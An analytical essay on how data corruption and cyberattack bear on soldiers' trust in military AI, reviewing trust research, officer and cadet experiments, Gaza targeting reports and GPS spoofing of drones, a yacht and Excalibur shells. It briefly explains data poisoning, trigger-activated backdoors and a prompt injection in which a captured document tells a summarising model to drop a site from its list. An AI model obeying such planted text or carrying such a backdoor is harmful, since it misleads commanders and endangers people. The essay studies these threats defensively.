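# Data integrity and cybersecurity as preconditions for trust in military AI systems

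## Trust, data integrity and the path from sensor to soldier

Armed forces use AI systems to steer drones, recognise targets in images and advise commanders. Most recent systems use machine learning, in which a program called a model works out its own rules from a large set of examples, so engineers don't have to write every rule by hand. These systems depend on both the examples used to train them and the data they receive in the field, and an enemy has good reason to corrupt both. Many people therefore argue that armed forces must secure their data before anyone can trust their AI systems.

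That claim does not distinguish between whether soldiers trust a system and whether they have good reason to. A crew can rely without question on a navigation receiver that is showing false positions, or ignore one that works perfectly.

### One observation, six stages

A reconnaissance drone flying over an orchard might photograph something long and green under the trees. The image goes from the sensor over a radio link to a database and then to a trained model, which produces a recommendation for an operator, and errors can enter at every stage.

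Haze or a dirty lens can spoil a sensor's image by accident. An enemy can also hang netting over a vehicle or park a wooden copy beside it. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input so that the model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The drone also senses its own position, usually from satellite signals, and an error in that position shifts the map location of everything it photographs. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed receiver will often show that it has no position, but a spoofed one can display a precise position that is wrong.

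The picture then travels by radio to a ground station. Hills and distance can break the link, and an enemy can jam it, listen in, or insert his own messages. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons, stress the integrity of messages between the wireless sensors that troops scatter before a battle. Public-key cryptography, in which each device proves its identity with a secret key, is a possible remedy, but somebody has to keep that key safe inside the device and get new keys to it over the air.

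The ground station files the picture in a database with a time and a place. Clerks mistype coordinates, and entries remain after the things they describe are gone. An intruder can change entries, delete them or add new ones. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O’Neill (2022) expect capable adversaries to inject false data and to swamp a headquarters with irrelevant material. They also note that armed forces can test hardware and software fairly easily, but data much less easily.

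Next the model classifies the image, for example as a rocket launcher with a score of 91%. If its training images came from deserts, it may fail in a leafy orchard even without enemy interference. An enemy who can alter the training data can do more damage. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with other American and allied agencies, explains that a model learns its decision logic from data, so whoever manipulates the data manipulates the logic. Corrupting training data is called data poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a white square on a vehicle's roof. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the attacker picks a trigger that rarely occurs and the model performs normally without it.

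A decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person, now combines the classification with other reports. A careless summary at this stage can turn "91%" into "launcher confirmed". If a language model writes the summary, it may also be open to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. The attack works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one combined text. A captured document could contain a line telling the model to leave the orchard off its list.

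Finally, the operator may be tired and misread the screen. An enemy can also undermine the operator's trust directly, since operators who see enough false alarms will learn to ignore the true ones. Balis and O'Neill want headquarters to keep fallback procedures ready for "the deliberate erosion of trust in the AI" as well as for the AI's breakdown.

Each stage normally accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. An officer who reads "launcher, orchard, 91%" cannot tell from that line whether the vehicle is a wooden decoy, the position is false or the entry is a month old.

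### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would cause harm. Nobody needs to trust a machine whose errors are harmless. This definition is close to one from 1995 by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the standard review of the subject, call the 1995 definition the most widely used but treat trust as an attitude that precedes this willingness. In their scheme, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

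Trust differs from reliance, which is acting on a system's output whether or not the user trusts it. A driver who distrusts the navigation display may follow it anyway because there is no map in the vehicle, and an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. How often soldiers follow a machine's advice therefore does not measure their trust in it.

Some scholars object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. They argue that only a being with intentions can betray us, so we can trust only such a being. Balis and O'Neill set this objection aside and require only positive expectations about how the system will behave, which is enough for most military purposes.

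A system's trustworthiness is how dependable it is in the conditions at hand, and a user's trust is calibrated when it matches that dependability. Lee and See call trust that is too high overtrust and trust that is too low distrust. In their terms, trust has good resolution if it rises and falls appreciably with the system's capability. It has functional specificity if it attaches to particular parts of the system, so that an operator can rely on the image classifier while doubting the position report beside it. An operator who trusts or distrusts the system only as a whole cannot respond to an attack on one stage of the path by doubting that stage alone.

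Automation bias is a form of excessive trust in which people accept a machine's output, or its lack of warnings, with less checking than is warranted. Cools and Maathuis, unusually, also use the term for too little trust. Lee and See report that when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the same pattern in flight simulators, where people with very good but imperfect automation missed problems that it failed to report, and also followed it against their own training. Its gravest military example is from the opening stage of the 2003 Iraq War, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but Army investigators found a culture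 of "trusting the system without question".

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm they had watched perform better. They also lost confidence faster in an algorithm that erred than in a human who did.

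Refusing to believe a machine is not always aversion. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He was right, but he later put the odds of a real attack at even, so the case hardly shows that his trust was precisely calibrated.

### Seven properties of data

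"Bad data" covers several different faults, and a safeguard against one can be useless against the next.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Freedom from unauthorised alteration, forgery or loss | An intruder moves a bridge 300 metres in the map database |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the facts at the time of recording | A scout misreads the grid and reports a mortar on the wrong hill |
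| Currency | Agreement with the world as it is now | A correct photograph shows a gun battery that drove off last night |
| Authenticity | Origin in the source that the data names | An enemy with a captured radio reports under a friendly call sign |
| Provenance | A record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way | A picture of a launcher circulates with no photographer, date or place |
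| Confidentiality | Secrecy from people who have no permission to read the data | The enemy obtains a copy of the patrol schedule |
| Availability | Access at the moment of need | Jamming cuts a drone's video while troops are crossing a river |

Official definitions separate these terms less clearly than the table does. NIST's glossary entry on *data integrity* gives a narrow sense, the absence of unauthorised alteration in storage, processing or transit, and a wider one that includes accidental change and loss. NIST defines *authenticity* separately, as the property that data came from its purported source, but it also lists a definition from US law that counts authenticity as part of integrity. The two overlap in forgery, since a forged order inserted into a database has a false origin and damages the database's integrity.

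The American intelligence community's definition, which the NSA guidance quotes, goes further still and makes integrity the degree to which data "can be trusted" because of its provenance, lineage and conformance with rules. That makes the claim that trust requires integrity nearly a tautology, whereas under the narrow sense of integrity the claim remains open to investigation. A standard for industrial control systems, which the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* reproduces, limits the term to the constancy of data values, excluding what those values represent and whether their source deserves trust.

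The NSA guidance recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that no longer match if anyone alters the file, and digital signatures, which tie a file to whoever signed it. If a drone photographs a fake launcher made of wood, signs the picture and sends it home, the hash will match, the signature will be valid, the picture will be recent and its provenance will be complete. None of these checks shows that the launcher is fake. The guidance acknowledges this limit for one such technique, secure labels that record the origin and editing of a media file, which do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

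Inconsistent use of the word "integrity" adds to the confusion. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an "integrity violation", meaning that the attacker has forced the system to perform contrary to its purpose. This refers to the integrity of the system's performance, so the term can apply even when the data are exactly what the camera recorded.

### How decoys spoil a good model

A little arithmetic shows how much damage an enemy can do without touching the software. Take 1,000 sites, of which one in ten is a real target. The system flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the other sites. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 targets and 45 of the 900 other sites, and the chance that a flagged site is a target is

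90 / (90 + 45) = 67%.

Even before any tampering, one flag in three is wrong. Ordinary sites outnumber targets nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

Now the enemy makes one in ten of the other sites look like a target. The system flags 90% of these 90 decoys, the same rate at which it flags real targets.

| Per 1,000 sites | No decoys | 90 decoys |
|---|---|---|
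| Flags on real targets | 90 | 90 |
| Flags on ordinary sites | 45 | 40.5 |
| Flags on decoys | 0 | 81 |
| All flags | 135 | 211.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 43% |

The model's parameters have not changed, so it will still score 90% and 5% if engineers retest it on their stored images. But the mix of objects in front of the camera has changed, and about 53 decoys would be enough to make a flag as likely to be wrong as right.

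The enemy can also mislead the system by hiding real targets. Suppose the enemy builds no decoys but conceals half of the real targets so well that the system flags them no more often than ordinary sites. The system then finds 47 or 48 targets instead of 90, and only 51% of its flags are right. The operator sees fewer flags than before, which looks like an improvement.

An officer who learned in training that two flags in three are right, and who trusts the system accordingly, has calibrated trust. Once the decoys go up, the same level of trust becomes overtrust, although neither the officer nor the model has changed. The only visible sign is that the number of flags rises from 135 to about 212, and a real build-up of enemy forces could cause the same rise.

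The flags are still useful, because a flagged site is a target 43% of the time, compared with 10% for a site picked at random. That difference amply justifies sending a second drone for a closer look, but a 43% chance is a very poor reason to fire.

### Four readings of the main claim

The claim that data integrity and cybersecurity are preconditions for trust in military AI can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

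The idea that data integrity is a precondition for trust may be a psychological claim that soldiers withhold trust when they doubt the data. Surveys and experiments can test this. The claim would fail if soldiers kept trusting systems whose data they had reason to doubt, or if their trust depended on other things altogether, such as the equipment's reputation or a sergeant's opinion. Even if the claim is true, soldiers' doubt gives no protection against an attack that nobody notices, because they must suspect the data before their trust can change.

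The claim that trust requires data integrity may be advice that soldiers should withhold trust when the data is doubtful, which no survey can refute. Whether the advice is good depends on the use and on the alternative, as the 43% flag shows. Refusing a machine's help has a drawback when the fallback is a tired analyst with the same photographs. Advising soldiers to trust a system less is also different from advising them not to use it.

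The claim may instead be that warranted trust requires sound data, whatever soldiers feel. A natural counterexample is a system that stays dependable on partly corrupted input, such as one that compares three sources of position and drops the one that disagrees. A defender can answer that this system still needs the other two sources to be sound. The question is then how much of the data must be sound, and in which of the seven properties, since integrity in the narrow sense does not protect against the wooden launcher.

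In the undisturbed half of the worked example, a third of the flags were wrong even though every record was intact. This counts against the strongest reading, that securing the data is enough to warrant trust in the system. Few people would state that reading so bluntly, but anyone who treats trust as a problem for the cybersecurity department to solve is assuming something like it.

### RUSI's case against a purely technical answer

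Balis and O'Neill argue that trust "cannot be assured solely by resolving issues of data integrity and interpretability", though they consider both important. Their paper on AI in command draws on existing literature and on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry.

The paper divides trust into five "trust points": the purpose for which a force deploys the system, the input data, the process that works on that data, the output, and the organisation around the whole. It multiplies the five, so if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. Taken literally, this makes some trust in the data necessary but never sufficient for trust in the system. Small shortfalls also compound, so five points at 0.9 each give only 0.59 overall. But the paper offers no scale for measuring any of the five, so the formula is better read as an illustration than as a finding.

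On interpretability, they argue that an explanation of a decision can be convincing without being true. An officer who receives a fluent reason with each recommendation may trust the system more than it deserves.

Balis and O'Neill conclude that concentrating on data quality and explanations may yield "a misplaced sense of reassurance about the technology". Some of the problems are organisational. Some commanders have sent intelligence back and asked for new material that fits what they already believed, which clean data will not prevent. A headquarters in which every layer checks and releases information in turn cannot keep pace with a fast system, and if staff merely speed up the old routine, they may end up monitoring decisions instead of making them. Balis and O'Neill also find that confidence in current British decision-support tools is high partly because the few users know the people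 who built them. That trust will weaken as the tools spread to people who do not know the developers.

Much of this concerns how to get officers to accept AI, which is a different aim from making AI deserve acceptance, and the paper moves between the two. One of its best examples serves both aims. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, and confidence returned. The paratroopers now knew that the supervisor had a strong reason to check the machine's work, although they had received no new data about the machine itself.

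## Surveys and experiments on soldiers' trust in AI advice

To test whether soldiers withhold trust when they doubt the data, researchers can ask them how much they trust a system or observe whether they act on its advice. Questionnaires measure trust more directly than behaviour does, since behaviour shows reliance. Most studies so far concern AI advice in general, and hardly any changed the data behind it.

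### Senior officers rate an imaginary AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a survey experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the US military will draw its generals and admirals from such officers.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment to measure how much precision matters to officers relative to other attributes, because nearly every officer would call precision important if asked directly. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army had adopted in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Every description had the same nine attributes, but a computer set the value of each at random. Descriptions with high and low precision were therefore alike in all other respects, on average, so a difference in their ratings must come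 from precision.

Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Answers averaged 0.59 for descriptions with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with maximum precision. Changing the precision from moderate to maximum therefore raised answers by 0.11 on average.

| Attribute | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | From air to ground or space | None of note |
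| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | From partial to full | −0.09 |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | From many to few | Lower trust |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Other countries using it | Between allies, partners and adversaries | None of note |

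Civilian casualties mattered to officers almost three times as much as precision. Trust fell once casualties rose above about 20, however much the AI contributed to the mission. Full autonomy put officers off most when the AI carried out strikes. Lushenko stresses international regulation, but trust averaged 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The officers seem to have valued having rules, whether international or American.

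The article is about strategic advice, but the officers read a scenario about an army technology in battle. Lushenko argues that such attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, and he invites scholars who disagree to write a more specific scenario. He also acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a real crisis.

None of the nine attributes concerned where the AI got its data, how old the data was or whether an enemy could tamper with it. Precision comes closest, but the officers had to take the stated precision as given, and in the field decoys can make such a figure misleading. The experiment therefore shows that officers prefer an AI they know to be precise, but not how they would react if they had reason to doubt the figure.

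Security came up anyway in the written comments. One officer had checked whether China used the technology, because the Chinese "may have adopted counters to it as well which could compromise the tech". Few officers seem to have given this much weight, since trust was about the same whichever country also had the AI. But another country's use of the AI only faintly suggests tampering, and officers might react quite differently to a report that an intruder had gained access to the database.

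### Cadets who could change their answers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured reliance instead of asking about it. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

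Respondents looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. Whether the advice was right was also random.

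| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

A separate table of summary statistics in the paper has higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human.

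The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly reacted to this information. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust. But the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random to both. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a false claim would have influenced them as much as a true one, although relying on such claims is usually sensible because testing normally improves a system.

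The cadets were also better at resisting bad advice. The paper's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow an AI's wrong advice about one of the easier aircraft 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59). Judging by the questionnaire alone, one would have expected the cadets to follow the AI at least as often as the public.

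The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the respondent's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 1,560 of the public's 3,510 easier rounds should have included AI advice, but the analysis covers 1,592. A cadet who was right the first time and then received matching advice had nothing to change, but would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

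The civilians were surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became everyday tools in between, which also makes the two groups harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. They accept that newer tools account for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those three years, because each group was surveyed in only one of the two years.

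The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and the public 43%, and only some of the public were American. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains when the paper's model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but this does not show that training caused it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

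Kahn and colleagues illustrate the danger of rejecting a correct machine with the case of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Protecting the ship's data from tampering would not have helped, because on this account the crew already had the correct answer.

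### False labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment came closer to corrupting what a soldier sees. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets in 2024 to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong.

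The labels had no statistically significant effect. The cadets did not make more bad decisions with false labels or fewer with correct ones, even in the blurrier films. In one set of films, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. A correct label might have helped most there, but it made no detectable difference.

The researchers had warned every cadet that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether, though they also think people simply prefer what they can see for themselves. The two explanations can't be separated without an unwarned group for comparison. If the warning was responsible, a general caution about bad data made the cadets discard the good data too. With 81 participants and rather wide margins of error, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

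The gunners, and the cadets judging the easier aircraft, could check the machine's advice by eye, which an officer who receives a target list at headquarters usually cannot do. The rounds most like headquarters work were the harder ones, in which Kahn and colleagues hid one of the aircraft's distinguishing features. They left these rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because respondents had no way of telling whether the advice was right.

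### Strike approvals in an experiment and in Gaza

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines headquarters work. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that tested a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in his blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

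Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest where many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, although Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study.

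West Point cadets had changed their answers about equally often for a human and an AI, so the two results look inconsistent. The difference may be due to the stakes, since approving a strike involves imagining harm to people and naming an aircraft in a survey does not. Shereshevsky cites earlier research in which people became reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings.

The Israeli participants may not have been wrong to hesitate, though the word "aversion" suggests they were. They approved fewer strikes on the machine's advice than on human officers' advice, but this was an error only if the machine's information was at least as good. A soldier might reasonably assume that a human officer had already thrown out the doubtful cases.

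The gap narrowed when participants had more information. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing pages of the article, describes the added information as three points of source data for each proposed strike. This is the strongest hint in any of these studies that soldiers care about data provenance.

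But showing a source does not verify it. Three intercepted messages on the screen would presumably reassure a participant just as much if an enemy had forged them all. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Approval rates alone cannot show whether the extra detail led participants to approve the right strikes.

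Press reports from Gaza describe military staff accepting AI advice almost automatically, rather than showing aversion to it. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marks suspected militants. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. UPI (2024) reports that an intelligence officer gave the Guardian the same figure and described handling dozens of targets.

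The Israeli army (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that the "system" was merely a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Its published account of its procedures adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

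Even if the 20-second reports are accurate, they do not refute the experiment, since superiors may have told an officer to use a system he distrusts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue, of which only automation bias involves trusting the machine too much.

Analysts may shorten their checks simply because there are so many targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 in a day. An analyst who spent half an hour on each of those 50 would need 25 hours to check one day's list. Participants in an experiment have no such queue, and they know that researchers will look at their answers. Those answers show what soldiers prefer when they have time to choose, which may predict little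 about what they would do on a busy night in a targeting cell.

According to the NZ Herald's reporting on Gaza, several Israeli intelligence officers had long worried that machine learning hid underlying flaws, and reports to senior leaders omitted how the intelligence had been derived. The participants in the experiment treated a human analyst's judgement differently from a machine's, but a commander could not have done so from such a report.

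### Operators who met more false alarms

Soldiers may also learn from a system's mistakes, without anyone explaining its data to them. Wilson, Long and colleagues tested this in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), with 22 qualified drone operators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. Each operator spent an hour in a flight simulator, searching a busy civilian area for an important target. Meanwhile, a target identifier raised alerts about enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to check each alert and confirm or deny it. The identifier was 90% accurate for half of the operators, with 10% false alarms, and 70% accurate for the rest, with 30% false alarms.

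Afterwards, the two groups scored about the same on both main trust questionnaires. On two individual questions, however, operators with the better identifier found it more consistent and were more willing to believe it over their own judgment when uncertain. The report's discussion section describes accuracy as a key influence on trust, but its abstract states that the manipulation failed to produce the intended difference.

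Fatigue may have affected the operators' trust. They arrived after a working day of more than 12 hours, and the most tired showed the largest gap in trust between the good identifier and the poor one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people have less energy for supervising a machine and so react more strongly to its failures. But the researchers divided 22 people into six groups, averaging fewer than four people each, so a couple of unusual answers could have produced the pattern.

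The laboratory had wanted 34 operators, but the pandemic cut recruitment short. A sample this small cannot show that operators ignore reliability, and earlier research gives good reason to think they don't. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Hancock and others, which pooled many studies and found that trust in robots depended more on the robot's performance than on the user's personality or the surroundings. The drone study does show that people may need more than an hour to notice a threefold rise in false alarms, or at least to change their general opinion of a system because of it. If an enemy corrupted the identifier's data to the same degree, operators might go on trusting it as much as before for that hour.

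A long record of good performance may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for soldiers, an attack would do the most harm to those whose system had been the most reliable.

Soldiers' trust in AI is difficult to measure because researchers developed most trust questionnaires with civilians or with young personnel who had little field experience. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to write a better one for the US Army. They surveyed 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. Some questions compared the AI with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier who might otherwise cover one's flank.

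Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the first version of their questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, because a statistical check of how the answers grouped together produced one factor that made little sense. In one live-fire exercise, they assigned 18 soldiers to groups whose drones succeeded more or less often, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The team also recorded focus groups and soldiers talking during exercises, and was still analysing the recordings in 2025. These recordings could show whether soldiers mention tampering or unsecured links without being prompted.

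### Two routes from data to trust

Corrupted data could lower a soldier's trust slowly, by causing the system to make errors that the soldier then notices. Trust could also change quickly, before the system has done anything, if someone tells the soldier that the data is sound or suspect.

Some evidence supports the fast route. Cadets relied more on an adviser after hearing that it was well tested, and the Israeli participants were more willing to accept a machine's target once they could see more of the basis for it. Both findings concern beliefs about a system, which did not have to be true. Soldiers who respond to assurances are well served if the assurances are honest, so whoever certifies a military dataset can greatly influence how much soldiers rely on it.

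Even this evidence is indirect, because testing and explanation are not the same as data integrity. A clean experiment would keep a system's accuracy fixed and vary only what soldiers know about its data. Lushenko's method could do this by adding a tenth attribute, such as whether the radio link is encrypted or whether an intruder has recently had access to the database, and an eleventh for the age of the data. Until somebody runs such an experiment, data security's absence from the factors found to affect officers' trust means only that it has not been tested.

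The slow route needs a different design, in which someone interferes with a machine while its operator is using it.

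## Satellite-guided shells in Ukraine under jamming and spoofing

The war in Ukraine has produced such interference on a huge scale, though not under controlled conditions. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam and spoof each other's satellite navigation. Soldiers see what their weapons hit and decide what to fire next. The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers towards its target with the help of the Global Positioning System (GPS).

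### Position from arrival times

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and each one broadcasts its own position and the exact time of sending. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, about 0.07 seconds later, and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect. It isn't, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite:

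measured distance to satellite i = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns x, y, z and b. Because the computed position depends on when the signals arrive, an attacker can change it without altering the satellites' messages.

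The satellites' signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* puts them at about −127 dBm, on a scale where every 10 units is a tenfold change in power. The Russian army's Zhitel jammer transmits at up to 10 kW, or +70 dBm. RUSI estimates that the jammer's signal loses 123 to 126 units over 30 km, leaving −53 to −56 dBm, which is still 12 to 25 million times as strong as the satellites' signals. A receiver can use a satellite signal's known code to pick it out of much stronger noise, but a margin of this size is normally far too large.

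American forces and some allies use an encrypted military signal, M-code, which an attacker cannot easily imitate. Encryption protects the signal's authenticity but not its availability, so M-code can still be jammed. One expert quoted in *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023), an article in The Economist, considers M-code about eight times harder to jam than the civilian signal, which helps only a little against a powerful transmitter nearby. An attacker might also record genuine M-code and rebroadcast it more strongly, though RUSI treats this as a hypothetical. The copied signal would pass as authentic, but its delay would cause the receiver to calculate a false position.

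A powerful jammer also creates problems for the side using it, because its signal reveals its location to enemy artillery and can drown out friendly radios.

### A drone and a yacht led astray

A spoofer has to imitate several satellites at once and get the timing right at the victim's antenna. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a University of Texas team did this to a drone at the White Sands missile range in June 2012. The drone, a standard model similar to those police forces use, was hovering about 18 metres up, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away.

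The team first sent copies of the satellite signals that matched the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, but were too faint to affect the receiver. They then raised the power until the copies were slightly stronger than the originals and the receiver began to follow them. At that point, the drone's computed position had hardly changed. When the team shifted the timing of the copies, the computed altitude rose, so the autopilot flew the drone downwards. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone drifting out of control.

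The drone's designers had partly guarded against bad GPS heights by measuring height with an altimeter alone. But the navigation program still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, which let the team push the drone down.

Shepard and colleagues judged a good spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer. Crashing a drone with a spoofer is fairly easy, but steering the drone is harder because the attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment.

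In June 2013 members of the same laboratory boarded a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with a spoofer the size of a briefcase. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* describes how their signals slowly overpowered the real ones without setting off an alarm. The false position made the yacht appear to have strayed a few degrees off course, so the crew corrected the supposed error. After several such manoeuvres the yacht was hundreds of metres off its intended track. The electronic chart still showed a straight line, although the wake curved behind the ship. Later experiments have tested whether operators can learn to notice spoofing.

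### The fall in Excalibur's hit rate

Ukraine received its first Excalibur shells in March 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. Hitting a target took many ordinary shells, and Excalibur was meant to do it with one. A gunner enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, the shell estimates its position using motion sensors and corrects that estimate with GPS.

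In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of the shell, and the New York Times published further details the next day. According to Kyiv Post's summary of both reports, the researchers had data on nearly 3,000 shells fired from American M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* relays that the share of confirmed successful strikes fell from 55% in January 2023 to 7% in July and 6% in August. The cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Since the cost rose about sixfold while the hit rate fell about ninefold, the two sets of figures probably aren't based on the same counts.

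The real hit rate in August may have been higher than 6%. The assessors relied on people seeing the impacts, and The Washington Post reports that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many went unobserved. If the assessors counted unseen impacts as failures, poor observation alone would have lowered the recorded rate. But it is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because observers would have had to miss about nine in ten hits if the real rate had stayed at 55%.

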